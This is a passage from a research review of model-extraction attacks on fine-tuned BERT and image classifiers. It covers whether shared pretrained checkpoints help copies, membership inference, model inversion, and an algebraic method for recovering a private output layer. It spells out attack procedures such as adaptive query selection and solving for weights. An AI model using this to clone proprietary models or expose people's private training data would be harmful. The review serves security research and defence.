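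BERT also needs little training data for some of these tasks. Krishna and colleagues trained versions of the oracle on a tenth of the real data, and these reached 90.4% on SST2 and 84.1 F1 on SQuAD. So a large part of the copies' accuracy comes from BERT itself, and they needed the oracle's answers mainly to learn what the task was.

### How closely the copies resembled the oracle

On real inputs, the Wikipedia copies gave the oracle's label for 94.9% of SST2 sentences and 82.2% of MNLI pairs. These figures are hard to judge alone, because two accurate models will agree on most inputs anyway. For SQuAD, Krishna and colleagues also measured agreement among five oracles trained from the same BERT-large checkpoint with the same data and settings but different random seeds. Each oracle scored between 90 and 90.5 F1.

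| Agreement on SQuAD (F1) | Real questions | Wikipedia queries | Random-word queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two oracles with different seeds | 90.4 | 53.0 | 41.2 |
| Oracle and Wikipedia copy | 86.6 | 59.2 | not reported |
| Oracle and random-word copy | 78.1 | not reported | 50.5 |

On real questions, both copies agreed with the oracle less than a second model trained on the owner's data would have. They agreed with it more than that second model would have on nonsense queries, by six points for Wikipedia queries and nine for random words, so the copies did learn something specific to this oracle. But agreement on nonsense was still low, even though the attacker had trained each copy on that kind of query. Krishna and colleagues take this as a sign of poor functional equivalence.

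One problem is that the oracle's answers to nonsense are arbitrary, and many of them change with the seed. Queries on which all the oracles agreed were better training material, though people could not make much sense of them. On a sample of these queries, human annotators gave the oracles' answer 23% of the time for Wikipedia text and 22% for random words, compared with 77% correct answers on real questions. Krishna and Papernot, in *How to steal modern NLP systems with gibberish?*, point out that an attacker could not normally select queries this way, because doing so requires several versions of the oracle.

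### The same checkpoint, the same architecture, or any good pretraining?

In the main experiment, the copy and the oracle started from the same checkpoint and therefore had the same architecture, and the checkpoint was one of the best available. Any of these could explain the copies' accuracy. Krishna and colleagues varied the starting point in several ways, beginning with BERT-base, which has 12 layers instead of 24. All the copies in the next table learned from Wikipedia queries.

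| Oracle built on | Copy built on | MNLI | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | BERT-large | 77.8% | 86.1 F1 |
| BERT-base | BERT-large | 76.3% | 84.2 F1 |
| BERT-base | BERT-base | 75.7% | 83.0 F1 |
| BERT-large | BERT-base | 72.5% | 81.2 F1 |

Write $LB$ for the score with a BERT-large oracle and a BERT-base copy, and likewise for the other pairs. The average gain from matching the oracle is then

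$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(LL+BB)-(LB+BL)\right]$$

which comes to about 2.4 points on MNLI and 1.9 on SQuAD. The average gain from using the larger copy is about 3 points on each. So both help, and the difference between them is not large. But the attacker chooses only the copy, and against either oracle BERT-large was the better choice. Even when the oracle was BERT-base, switching from the matching model to the larger one added 0.6 points on MNLI and 1.2 on SQuAD.

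Krishna and colleagues then tried XLNet-large, a pretrained model from outside the BERT family and generally a stronger one. It copied the BERT-large oracle better than BERT-large did, with 89.2 F1 against 86.1 on Wikipedia queries and 80.9 against 79.1 on random words. Trained on the real questions and answers, XLNet-large led by 2.2 points. If BERT-large had benefited much from sharing the oracle's checkpoint, that lead should have shrunk when both models learned from the oracle's answers. It grew to 3.1 points with Wikipedia queries and fell to 1.8 with random words, which is no clear sign of a benefit. (The questions changed along with the answers, so XLNet may also just cope better with odd text.)

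The copy without a pretrained language model did much worse. It used QANet, a small question-answering network whose 1.3 million weights all start from random values. When Krishna and colleagues trained it on the real SQuAD questions with the oracle's answers, it reached 79.5 F1, almost the same as with the correct answers (79.6), so it could learn the task from the oracle. Its score fell to 58.9 F1 with Wikipedia queries and 55.9 with random words. The drop from real data to Wikipedia queries was about 20 points for QANet, compared with only 4.5 for BERT-large.

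Even the QANet in those figures had a little pretraining, in the form of GloVe, a published table of word vectors. Without GloVe, QANet scored 70.3 F1 on real questions with the oracle's answers, 54.0 on Wikipedia queries and 43.2 on random words. A network without pretraining has to learn English from its training examples, and nonsense queries contain very little English. QANet also differs from BERT in size and design, so a BERT-large with random starting weights would have been a cleaner control.

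For an attacker who wants accuracy, a strong starting point matters more than a matching one. Krishna and colleagues call matching architectures "a secondary concern", and their numbers support this, although a two-point difference is not negligible. They report single figures without error bars, so the smallest differences may be noise.

Their controls don't separate the effect of a shared checkpoint from that of a shared architecture, because BERT-base and BERT-large differ in both. Separating the two would require a second BERT-large, pretrained separately, starting from different random weights. They also report only accuracy for the mismatched pairs, so their results don't show whether XLNet-large, the most accurate copy, was also the most faithful.

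*MeaeQ* (2023) proposes a way to choose more informative queries and measures agreement between the oracle and the copy. It tested a hate-speech classifier with a limited number of queries, using BERT-base, RoBERTa-base and XLNet-base each as both oracle and copy. Earlier ways of choosing queries did well only when the oracle and the copy were the same model, whereas MeaeQ's queries gave high agreement for all the pairs. So using the same model can matter more when the attacker has few queries and chooses them badly, and better queries make up for much of the difference between models.

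### Why a pretrained checkpoint is more than a shared seed

In the Fashion-MNIST experiment described earlier, Jagielski and colleagues found that sharing both the oracle's random starting weights and its order of training examples raised a copy's agreement with the oracle on test pictures by only 0.3 percentage points. The effect was larger on unusual inputs. On pictures altered to mislead the oracle, agreement was 73.6% with both shared and 67.1% with neither. On uniform noise, the figures were 65.7% and 60.2%. Sharing only the starting weights or only the order gave no improvement over sharing neither.

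The starting point matters more when it is a pretrained model such as BERT than when it is random. Random starting weights contain no information about clothes, so the oracle and the copy must both learn everything from the same training data, and a copy with another seed ends up about as good. BERT's weights already contain most of the finished model's information about language, and fine-tuning at a low learning rate changes them only slightly. An attacker who starts from BERT therefore doesn't need queries to obtain this information.

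There is also a theoretical reason to expect a head start to matter. Jagielski and colleagues cite a proof that learning a deep *random* network can take a number of examples exponential in its depth. The proof covers methods that use the data only through noisy averages, and they count ordinary gradient descent among these. They conclude that an efficient attack must either use the data in some other way or assume that the oracle differs from a random network in some specific respect. An attacker who starts from BERT assumes that the oracle processes language roughly as BERT does, which is a safe assumption for a fine-tuned language model.

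Another good language model provides much the same knowledge as the oracle's own checkpoint, as the XLNet result shows. Only the oracle's checkpoint can provide the same internal features and quirks. These should affect mainly inputs where good models differ, and ordinary test accuracy much less. Even on those inputs, a shared checkpoint does not fully determine the answers. Krishna and colleagues' five SQuAD oracles shared a checkpoint, a dataset and all their settings, but agreed at only 41.2 F1 on random words. Oracles with different checkpoints might agree even less, but the experiment did not include any.

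### Finding the oracle's mistakes through the copy

Inputs that cause mistakes are a better test of whether sharing a checkpoint matters. In *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!*, He, Lyu and colleagues (2021) copied BERT-based classifiers, searched for misspelled texts that fooled the copies, and counted how often those texts also fooled the original classifiers. For AG News, a task of sorting news articles into four topics, the attacker made 112,000 queries using articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, at an estimated cost of $112.

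| Oracle built on | Copy built on | Copy's accuracy | Misspelled texts that fooled the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | BERT-large | 91.0% | 59.3% |
| BERT-base | BERT-large | 90.7% | 37.2% |
| BERT-base | BERT-base | 90.5% | 47.5% |
| BERT-large | BERT-base | 89.9% | 42.7% |
| RoBERTa-base | BERT-base | 89.5% | 36.4% |
| XLNet-base | BERT-base | 89.3% | 34.4% |
| XLNet-large | BERT-base | 89.7% | 32.7% |
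| RoBERTa-large | BERT-base | 89.7% | 27.7% |

All the copies were about equally accurate, but their usefulness for finding the oracle's mistakes varied by a factor of two. The formula above gives an average gain from matching, across the four BERT pairs, of about half a point in accuracy and 13 points in the share of texts that fooled the oracle. When the oracle was BERT-base, the stronger copy did worse on the second measure, at 37.2% compared with 47.5% for the matching copy. An attacker who wants to fool the oracle should therefore prefer a matching base, while one who wants a cheap replacement should use the strongest base available.

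The RoBERTa-base row nearly separates the effect of the checkpoint from that of the architecture. RoBERTa-base has the same arrangement of layers as BERT-base but was pretrained separately, on more text and with a different vocabulary. The share of texts that fooled the oracle fell from 47.5% to 36.4%, which suggests that the checkpoint matters beyond the architecture. However, RoBERTa may just tolerate misspellings better, and the experiment didn't include an attack on a RoBERTa oracle through a RoBERTa copy. Robustness alone can't explain the results for the two sizes of BERT, because each size was easiest to fool through a copy of its own size.

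The results also depended on the task. When both the oracle and the copy were BERT-base and the attacker made one query per training example, 35.5% of the misspelled texts fooled the oracle for Yelp reviews, 48.6% for Trustpilot reviews and 64.9% for blog topics. These rates include texts that the oracle would have got wrong anyway, which matters more for Trustpilot, where its accuracy on clean texts was 85.5%, than for the blogs, where it was 97.1%. With five times as many queries, the rate rose to 76.5% for the blogs but stayed about the same for Trustpilot.

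### What the copies revealed about training data

*Killing One Bird with Two Stones* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2021) examines whether a copy reveals private facts about the people in the oracle's training data. *Extracted BERT Model Leaks More Information than You Think!* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2022) extends the work. In both papers, the attacker already has a text from the training set and uses a small classifier on the copy's internal features to infer something the text's owner would keep private. For Trustpilot reviews and blogs, this is the author's age group and gender. For AG News, it is which of five people the article names.

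He, Chen and colleagues report their results as "empirical privacy", meaning 100 minus the attacker's score. Turned back into scores, they look like this.

| Dataset | Most common value every time | Features from plain BERT | Features from the copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (F1) | 50.1 | 30.6 | 79.4 to 86.1 |
| Blogs (accuracy) | 50.4% | 56.0% | 64.4% to 66.1% |
| Trustpilot (accuracy) | 61.9% | 50.6% | 62.3% to 65.0% |

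The gain is large on AG News and moderate on blogs. On Trustpilot, the copies were at most about three points better than guessing the most common value, which hardly supports the paper's description of the leakage as severe. With plain BERT, the classifier did worse than this guess on two of the three datasets, so plain BERT is a poor baseline.

It is also doubtful that the leak comes from the oracle's training data. One blog copy was trained on so few and such unsuitable queries that it picked the right topic out of ten only 18.0% of the time, but its features still revealed age and gender with 64.4% accuracy. The best blog copy picked the right topic 95.6% of the time, and the accuracy for age and gender was 65.6%. If the information had come from the oracle, the failed copy would probably contain much less of it. Almost any fine-tuning may make it easier for a small classifier to extract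 this information from BERT's features. The researchers could have checked this by fine-tuning BERT on a similar task with public labels and no oracle.

A mismatched base made little difference when Chen, He and colleagues used BERT-base to copy six Trustpilot oracles. Accuracy on age and gender was 64.0% with the oracle also built on BERT-base and 61.9% to 63.4% with the other five, where guessing gives 61.9%. The copy of the BERT-base oracle was the least accurate of the six at judging reviews, with 85.2% against 85.4% to 86.1%, probably because BERT-base made the weakest oracle.

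Knowing the checkpoint is more useful to an attacker who tests the oracle directly for traces of its training data. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026) examined membership inference, in which the attacker tries to tell whether a given text was in the fine-tuning set. The attack compares the fine-tuned model with a reference model. The best reference was a model trained on data from the same distribution as the oracle's. The next best was the pretrained model the owner had started from, ahead of related models of similar size. The attack quickly weakened as the reference became less similar in design or training data.

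*Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) found a milder version of this pattern when recovering the fine-tuning examples themselves. The method compares the oracle with a base model. When the oracle was a mathematics model built on Llama 2-7B, that same base worked best, but others also worked.

### From BERT to current language models

Unlike the models in the BERT experiments, today's oracles usually return prose and go through more stages of training. *"Yes, My LoRD." Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation* (2024) points out that developers use reinforcement learning to align chatbots with what people want, whereas the usual extraction attack just trains the copy to reproduce collected answers. It proposes an extraction method closer to alignment training. A public base checkpoint predates alignment, so even an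 attacker who starts from the right one still has to obtain the effects of alignment through queries.

Recent work on ordinary distillation, where developers have permission and often full access to the teacher, again supports using strong starting points. *KDFP* (2026) compared students that had the teacher's design but fewer layers with students that had been pretrained separately. The cut-down students' internal features are easy to line up with the teacher's, while those of separately pretrained students usually have to be translated before comparison. Even so, the cut-down students did so badly on the available training budgets that the paper leaves them out of its main results. Earlier work had made such students succeed by pretraining them in full, which is now often too expensive. A matching design was therefore of little use without intact pretraining, even to developers with access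 to the teacher's internals.

A better starting point also seems to matter less as the training data grows. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training* (2026) distilled a teacher into Llama 3.1-8B, starting from either the raw base or a version fine-tuned on the same training set. The fine-tuned start gave better results for most dataset sizes between 10,000 and 939,000 examples, but its lead narrowed as the data increased. It had also received an extra round of training, so the comparison is not quite even. Both students came from the same base, so the experiment measures the value of a stronger start, not the value of sharing a checkpoint with the teacher.

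In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) found that distillation improved small language models by up to 10% on average and larger ones by only about 1.3%. The teacher's own performance had little effect on the student's. Students could answer more accurately without reproducing the teacher's way of reasoning, so a high benchmark score is weak evidence of faithful copying, as it was with BERT.

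A copy can remain closer to its own starting checkpoint than to the model it was trained to imitate. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 3 into a copy of Meditron-7B, which descends from Llama 2, and compared the models' answers to 1,000 medical prompts. On BERTScore, which rates the similarity of two texts by their BERT features, the copy scored 0.42 against Meditron and 0.54 against its own base. The original Llama 3 scored 0.50 against Meditron, so by this measure training moved the copy away from its target. Cosine similarity to Meditron rose slightly with training, from 0.32 to 0.35, but the copy was still closer to its base, at 0.51. The study did not train a second copy from Llama 2, so it doesn't show whether starting from Meditron's own ancestor helps.

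Models from different companies can agree as closely as models from the same family, even when neither was copied from the other. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compared the predictions of eleven language models on BoolQ, the same yes-or-no questions that Krishna and colleagues had used, and scored how well one model's predictions account for another's on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama 3.1-70B and Llama 3.3-70B, which come from the same family, scored 0.956. But Llama 3.3-70B and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.852, which is higher than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 (0.838) or the 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models (0.795). An attacker whose copy scores 0.85 may therefore have gained nothing from the queries, because a strong public model can score that high without seeing any of the oracle's answers.

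## Does a shared checkpoint help as much with image classifiers?

The copies of BERT gained more from a strong starting point than from one that matched the oracle's. For image classifiers, the usual starting point is a network pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. In the best-known extraction experiments, the oracle and the copy both started from such a network. Later researchers tested oracles that didn't, and copies that started from a different network than the oracle.

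### Knockoff Nets and the challenge to it

*Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) assumes an attacker who doesn't know the oracle's architecture, its training data or even what its classes mean. The attacker sends the oracle photographs from a large public collection, records the probabilities it returns for all classes, and trains a copy on them. The paper reports that random photographs unlike the oracle's training data were enough for a good copy, that the copy could have a different architecture, and that a reasonable copy of an image-analysis API could cost as little as $30.

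Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*. They fine-tuned both the five oracles and their copies from ResNet34, a public pretrained network, and queried the oracles with 100,000 ImageNet photographs.

| Oracle's task | Oracle | Copy | Oracle in the original paper | Copy in the original paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (Caltech, 256 classes) | 74.6% | 72.2% | 78.8% | 75.4% |
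| Birds (CUBS, 200 classes) | 77.2% | 70.9% | 76.5% | 68.0% |
| Diabetic eye disease (5 classes) | 71.1% | 53.5% | 58.1% | 47.7% |
| Traffic signs (43 classes) | 98.1% | 94.8% | not tested | not tested |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 94.6% | 88.2% | not tested | not tested |

The original result held up, apart from a large shortfall on the retina scans. The query images didn't need to show the same things as the oracle's training data. ImageNet contains 42% of the Caltech categories and, by Atli and colleagues' count, none of the traffic signs, but the copy lost only about three points on each dataset.

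They then attacked two oracles that had not been pretrained, a 5-layer network for traffic signs and a 9-layer one for CIFAR-10. The copies still started from an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet34 or VGG16.

| Oracle | Oracle's accuracy | ResNet34 copy | VGG16 copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, from ResNet34 | 98.1% | 94.8% | 90.1% |
| Traffic signs, from random weights | 91.5% | 54.5% | 56.2% |
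| CIFAR-10, from ResNet34 | 94.6% | 88.2% | 82.9% |
| CIFAR-10, from random weights | 84.5% | 61.4% | 64.7% |

The big drop comes from changing the oracle while keeping the copy's starting point the same. One plausible reason is that a pretrained oracle extracts meaningful features from ImageNet photographs, so its outputs on them are informative, whereas the outputs of a small network trained only on traffic signs may be almost arbitrary. But the two small oracles also differ from the others in depth, accuracy and training procedure, so we can't tell from the table how much of the drop is due to the lack of pretraining.

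It does contain a rough test of whether matching the oracle's base model helps. On the ResNet34 oracles, ResNet34 made a better copy than VGG16 by 4.7 and 5.3 points. On the oracles trained from random weights, where neither base matched, ResNet34 was worse by 1.7 and 3.3 points. Matching the oracle therefore probably accounts for several points of ResNet34's lead, since ResNet34 isn't simply the better network for these tasks. These are single figures without error bars.

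A bad set of queries hurt the copies more than a mismatched network did. When Atli and colleagues used the retina scans as queries against the other four ResNet34 oracles, the copies reached only 3.9% to 41.9%, even though they shared the oracle's base. Gaps in a good query set also hurt the copy. The CIFAR-10 oracle classified few ImageNet photographs as "deer" or "horse", and the copy lost the most on these classes, 11 and 17 points.

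Returning only the top label also hurt the attacker, especially with many classes. The bird copy fell from 54.8% with full probabilities to 18.0%, and the object copy from 68.5% to 41.9%, while the traffic-sign copy lost less than a point. Atli and colleagues describe the loss on CIFAR-10 as low or zero, but in their figures the copy fell from 71.1% to 53.6%. They also don't explain why the full-probability results in this test are well below those in their main experiment for birds (70.9%) and CIFAR-10 (88.2%), so differences of a few points elsewhere in the paper deserve some caution.

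I don't think the two papers conflict much.

'Knockoff Nets' showed that extraction works against pretrained oracles that return full probabilities for varied photographs. Atli and colleagues confirmed this, then showed that each of these conditions matters. They also built a filter meant to detect an attacker's queries by their difference from the oracle's training data. It caught 93% to 99% of ImageNet queries for four of the oracles, but for Caltech it caught only 63% and wrongly flagged 44% of legitimate pictures. They concede that an attacker with plenty of unlabelled pictures from the oracle's domain would get past any such filter and make a better copy, but they did not test this.

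### Copying an adapter on a public vision model

A LoRA adapter leaves the base's weights unchanged, so an attacker with the right base is missing only the adapter and the output layer. *StolenLoRA* (Wang, Teng and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this helps. The oracles were five classifiers with rank-4 adapters, built on ViT-Base, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k. The attacker trains another rank-4 adapter on either the same base or a different one.

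The attacker in this study knows the names of the oracle's classes. A language model turns each name into varied descriptions of a picture, specifying the subject, background, pose, lighting and style, and a public image generator draws them. In the simple version of the attack, the oracle labels a random selection of these pictures. The other version spends queries more selectively:

1. Train a first copy on ten generated pictures per class, using the class named in each description as the label. This takes no queries.
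2. Generate a new batch. If the copy predicts the intended class with at least 95% confidence, keep that label without asking the oracle.
3. From the remaining pictures, where the copy disagrees with the description or is unsure, send the oracle those with the lowest confidence.
4. Train on both groups and repeat until the query budget runs out. During training, gradually blend the labels with the copy's own predictions, which softens the effect of wrong labels.

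The table gives success rates after 10,000 queries. The success rate is the copy's accuracy divided by the oracle's, so it doesn't measure fidelity or recovery of the adapter's weights. The *Knockoff Nets* attack drew its queries from three million captioned web images.

| Task | Same base: Knockoff Nets | Same base: random | Same base: selected | Other base: Knockoff Nets | Other base: random | Other base: selected |
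|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 80.5% | 85.5% | 83.1% | 7.7% | 51.9% | 56.9% |
| Objects | 90.7% | 92.8% | 94.5% | 43.8% | 54.8% | 68.8% |
| Indoor scenes | 92.6% | 96.3% | 96.6% | 48.9% | 69.2% | 76.1% |
| Food | 90.6% | 86.8% | 88.5% | 15.9% | 47.4% | 48.9% |
| Flowers | 77.3% | 95.0% | 88.7% | 14.4% | 60.1% | 62.0% |

The abstract gives a success rate of up to 96.60%, "even in cross-backbone scenarios", but that figure comes from the same-base test. The best result with the other base was 76.09%.

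With the same base, better queries made only a moderate difference on most tasks, and for food the older attack worked best. The difference was much larger with the other base. Replacing web images with generated pictures of birds raised the success rate by 5 points with the same base and 44 with the other. Selecting queries by disagreement helped on every task with the other base, but lowered the result for birds and flowers with the same base. Similarly, *MeaeQ* found that matching models mattered most for text classifiers when the queries were poor. Even with the same base, though, an attack that trained its image generator from scratch never exceeded 3.2%.

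A likely explanation is that two models with the same base compute the same features for any picture, so the oracle's answers to irrelevant photographs still provide information about its adapter. If the bases differ, a copy can learn to imitate the oracle on those photographs in a way that doesn't work for birds. Wang, Teng and colleagues trained a copy from the other base on the oracle's training data, and the copy's predictions matched the oracle's more closely on test pictures than on unrelated web images. They didn't run the same comparison with a matching base.

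The gap of 20 to 40 points between the two "selected" columns still overstates the value of a match. The other base was a ViT-Base pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images from the smaller ImageNet-1k dataset. Because its training data and method were different, it may have been a worse starting point for these tasks whatever the oracle was built on. As with BERT, a fairer comparison would need a second network pretrained in the same way. The fingerprinting study's CIFAR-10 test is cleaner in this respect, and it also favoured the matching base.

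Ten thousand queries amount to 50 per bird species and about 150 per type of indoor scene. Wang, Teng and colleagues plot accuracy for smaller budgets but don't tabulate it. The plots show the selective attack improving quickly with the same base and more steadily with the other. When the oracle returned only its top label, the random attack's accuracy on birds fell from 75.35% to 67.00% with the same base. With the other base the effect was mixed, and accuracy on objects rose from 51.75% to 56.69%.

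They present the small size of adapters as a special weakness, but they didn't attack a fully fine-tuned oracle for comparison. Some of the copies' accuracy also doesn't come from the oracle, because class names and a public image generator are enough to train a classifier of some quality.

Their proposed defence is to train two adapters, $L_A$ and $L_B$, and answer each query with one of them at random. The training minimises

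$$\mathcal{L}(L_A)+\mathcal{L}(L_B)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(L_A\,\|\,L_B)$$

where the first two terms are the adapters' errors on the task and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much their output probabilities differ. A larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on disagreement. The attacker then learns from inconsistent answers.

On birds with the same base, the defence cut the accuracy of the *Knockoff Nets* copy from 70.90% to 20.78%. The random StolenLoRA attack lost 22.95 points and the selective one lost 9.63, leaving it at about 64%. With the other base, the random attack lost 15.63 points and the selective one 14.34. The defence therefore works best against the attack that was already weaker. With the defence in place, an honest customer who sends the same picture twice may also get two different answers. The tests didn't include an attacker who knows about the second adapter.

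### When reusing more of the oracle hurts the attacker

*Gecko* is the most favourable case for reuse, because the attacker has the oracle's exact encoder. The system is meant for confidential data such as medical images. Users run the public encoder on their own machines and send the encrypted features to the server, which applies its private head without decrypting them. The designers wanted to know whether giving out the encoder makes the head easier to copy.

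The encoder takes features from 52 points in a frozen ResNet50v2 and compresses each group to 2,000 numbers with a fixed random projection, giving the one-layer private head 104,000 numbers per picture. For the test, the oracle sorted pictures into the 101 categories of Caltech101 with 95.48% accuracy, and the attacker sent ImageNet photographs and received full probabilities. These were the results after 6,400 queries:

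| What the attacker kept fixed | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing; all weights trainable from the pretrained start | 85.71% |
| The ResNet50v2 backbone | 83.38% |
| The whole public encoder, including the projection | 55.81% |

Free tuning gave the best copy at every budget of 200 queries or more. According to *Gecko*, this is because an attacker who tunes everything can adapt the features to the task, while one who freezes the encoder can adjust only what comes after it.

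The frozen encoder can't be the cause, since the oracle uses the same one. Some head would therefore copy the oracle perfectly, but training failed to find it, partly because the head is so large. For each of the 101 categories, the attacker must determine 104,000 weights, but 6,400 queries supply only 6,400 equations. Infinitely many heads fit the answers, and most of them may do badly on new pictures. Free tuning involves even more weights, so the shortage of equations isn't the whole explanation. But free tuning starts from useful pretrained features and can reshape them, whereas the third attacker has to learn a very large new layer from few examples.

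The result shows that freezing the encoder was a bad strategy at this budget. Knowing the encoder does the attacker no harm, because they can always start from it and leave it trainable. With exact scores and around 104,000 sufficiently varied queries, solving $Q=WH$ would in principle determine the head, apart from a constant that can't be recovered from probabilities. The experiment used far fewer queries and excluded attackers who send made-up feature vectors instead of features from real pictures.

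All three attackers began with the right pretrained backbone, so their results don't show how much the backbone itself helped. A separate test on CIFAR-10 examined this more directly by comparing a copy with a different backbone and projection, one with the oracle's backbone, and one with the oracle's whole encoder. Greater overlap did not consistently improve the copy, so generic public weights were of little extra use to an attacker who already had a comparable network. Exposing part of a model's *task-trained* weights, which contain the owner's own training, raised the copy's accuracy by 43 to 44 points at 5,000 queries.

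The head was also easier to copy when the designers used features from the end of the backbone instead of a mixture from all levels. Copies became 19 to 27 points more accurate, even though the total stayed at about 100,000 numbers. By the end of the backbone, much of the detail that doesn't matter for classification is gone, so the attacker has a simpler relation to learn. An ordinary classifier fine-tuned from ResNet50v2 was easier to copy as well. With 6,400 queries, the copy reached 93.11% accuracy, less than two points below the original.

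### What the fine-tuned model reveals about private pictures

An attacker may want the owner's data more than the model. In *Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning in the Wild*, Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried membership inference on images rather than text. They pretrained a ResNet20 on Caltech101 and fine-tuned all its layers on each of three other datasets.

Their attacker has pictures from the same distribution as the private data and uses some of them to fine-tune a "shadow model" in the same way as the oracle. Since the attacker knows which pictures went into the shadow model, they can train a small classifier on the shadow model's scores to distinguish members from non-members. The attacker then applies that classifier to the oracle's scores.

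The results below are AUC values, the chance that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Private dataset | Membership in the private data | Same, with a VGG16 shadow model | Membership in the base's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.954 | 0.947 | 0.522 |
| Flowers | 0.994 | 0.964 | 0.528 |
| Faces | 0.998 | 0.977 | 0.495 |

An attacker could learn a great deal about the fine-tuning data from the oracle, but almost nothing about the pretraining data. The pretraining data is still exposed if the base is public, because an attacker can query the base directly, and there the attack on its training data reached 0.906. Freezing more of the network made the private fine-tuning data harder to detect, presumably because fewer weights could memorise it.

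Using the wrong architecture for the shadow model lowered the attack's score by at most 0.03. Knowing the oracle's base therefore seems to matter much less here than having similar data. However, both networks had been pretrained on the same pictures, and Zou and colleagues didn't test a shadow model without pretraining. The private datasets were also small. The flower oracle had at most about 35 pictures per class, which makes memorisation more likely than in a large commercial model. For CIFAR-100, the attack found every member, but 22% of the pictures it identified as members were not.

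Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Model Inversion Attack against Transfer Learning*, tried to reconstruct a picture from the scores an oracle gives it. In their example, someone who sees only the output of a hospital's model might be able to rebuild a patient's X-ray. The attack recovers an input sent to the model rather than the training set. The attacker never queries the oracle, but has the base model's weights, knows how the owner fine-tuned it, and has about ten pictures per class of the kind the oracle was trained on.

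The first of the two proposed methods also requires data like the base's training set. The attacker trains one network to turn the base's internal features back into pictures and another to turn the oracle's scores into those features, then connects the two. The second method does not need such data. The attacker expands the few private-type pictures by adding noise or mixing them with other pictures, trains a stand-in for the oracle on the result, and learns to invert the stand-in.

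For faces, the base was trained to recognise 426 people and the oracle 100 others. The reconstruction error was 0.857 with the first method and 0.872 with the second, compared with 0.834 for an attacker who could query the oracle freely. For handwritten digits, the base was trained on pictures of clothing. The first method failed, while the second reached 0.835, close to the 0.821 of the attacker with query access. Ye and colleagues also tried the 16-layer VGG-Face as a base, but it was too large for their equipment to invert, so the results come only from small networks and small pictures.

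The failed digit reconstructions had an error score of 0.863, only 0.028 worse than the successful ones, so the claim of success depends mainly on how the pictures look. A recognisable face may also reveal less than it seems to, because the attacker already has about ten photographs of each person and can tell from the oracle's scores which person is in the picture. An average of that person's photographs might be recognisable too. Ye and colleagues don't compare their reconstructions with such an average, so it is unclear how much of the particular photograph they recovered.

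## Can the private part of the weights be recovered exactly when the rest is public?

The copies in the last two sections are built to imitate the oracle's answers, not to match its weights. If the owner froze a public encoder and trained only a new output layer, an attacker can find the missing weights by solving a set of linear equations. Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues (2021) worked this out for BERT in *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models*. They call the setting "grey-box" because the attacker can look inside the encoder but can only query the finished model.

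### Solving for the output layer

Let $h(x)$ be the features that the public encoder computes for a text $x$. The private layer turns them into one logit per class:

$$z(x)=W\,h(x)+b$$

Only $W$ and $b$ are unknown. If the API returns logits and there are $n$ features, $n+1$ queries are enough, provided that the vectors $(1,h(x))$ are linearly independent. (The extra 1 multiplies the bias.)

If the API returns probabilities, the attacker divides one by another, which cancels the normalising sum, and takes the logarithm:

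$$\log\frac{p_i(x)}{p_1(x)}=(w_i-w_1)\cdot h(x)+(b_i-b_1)$$

The equations are still linear, but they contain only differences between the classes' weights and biases. The attacker therefore sets the weights and bias of class 1 to zero and solves for the others. The resulting layer gives the same probabilities as the owner's for every input, although its weights and biases differ from the owner's $W$ and $b$.

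In an invented example, an oracle takes one feature and returns probabilities for three classes. These are 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 when the feature is 0, and 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25 when it is 1. Relative to class 1, the odds of class 2 rise from 1/2 to 2 and those of class 3 from 1/2 to 1, so each unit of the feature multiplies them by 4 and 2 respectively. The attacker can therefore calculate, without another query, that when the feature is 2 the odds are 8 and 2, and the probabilities are 1/11, 8/11 and 2/11.

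BERT-base has 768 features, so its output layer has 768 weights and a bias for each class. With three classes, that makes 3 × 769 = 2,307 numbers, of which 2 × 769 = 1,538 can be recovered from probabilities. Each answer gives two independent numbers, because the three probabilities sum to 1, so 769 independent queries are enough. More classes don't require more queries, because each additional class adds 769 unknowns but also one more number per answer.

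Earlier algebraic attacks needed to choose the vector entering the layer, so that they could raise one coordinate at a time and read off a column of $W$ from the change in the logits. Someone who can send only text can't do this, because they would have to find a sentence that produces a given feature vector. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues show that knowing the features is enough. They prove that vectors drawn uniformly from a cube are linearly independent with probability 1. The features of real sentences aren't uniform, so whether they are independent enough has to be tested by experiment. Solving with the minimum number of queries can also be numerically unstable, so in practice the attack uses more queries and computes a least-squares solution.

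### Frozen and fine-tuned encoders

The attack was tested on SST2 (sentiment) and MNLI (whether one sentence implies another), using BERT-base and BERT-small (4 layers, 512 features).

| Task and encoder | Frozen: oracle's accuracy | Frozen: queries | Frozen: agreement | Fine-tuned: oracle's accuracy | Fine-tuned: queries | Fine-tuned: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, BERT-base | 75% | 769 | 100% | 91% | 1,821 | 83% |
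| SST2, BERT-small | 70% | 513 | 100% | 87% | 1,821 | 79% |
| MNLI, BERT-base | 43% | 1,536 | 100% | 83% | 3,456 | 44% |
| MNLI, BERT-small | 45% | 1,024 | 100% | 77% | 3,584 | 44% |

(The original table has the two frozen MNLI query counts the other way round, but the text gives twice the number of features, which is 1,536 for BERT-base.)

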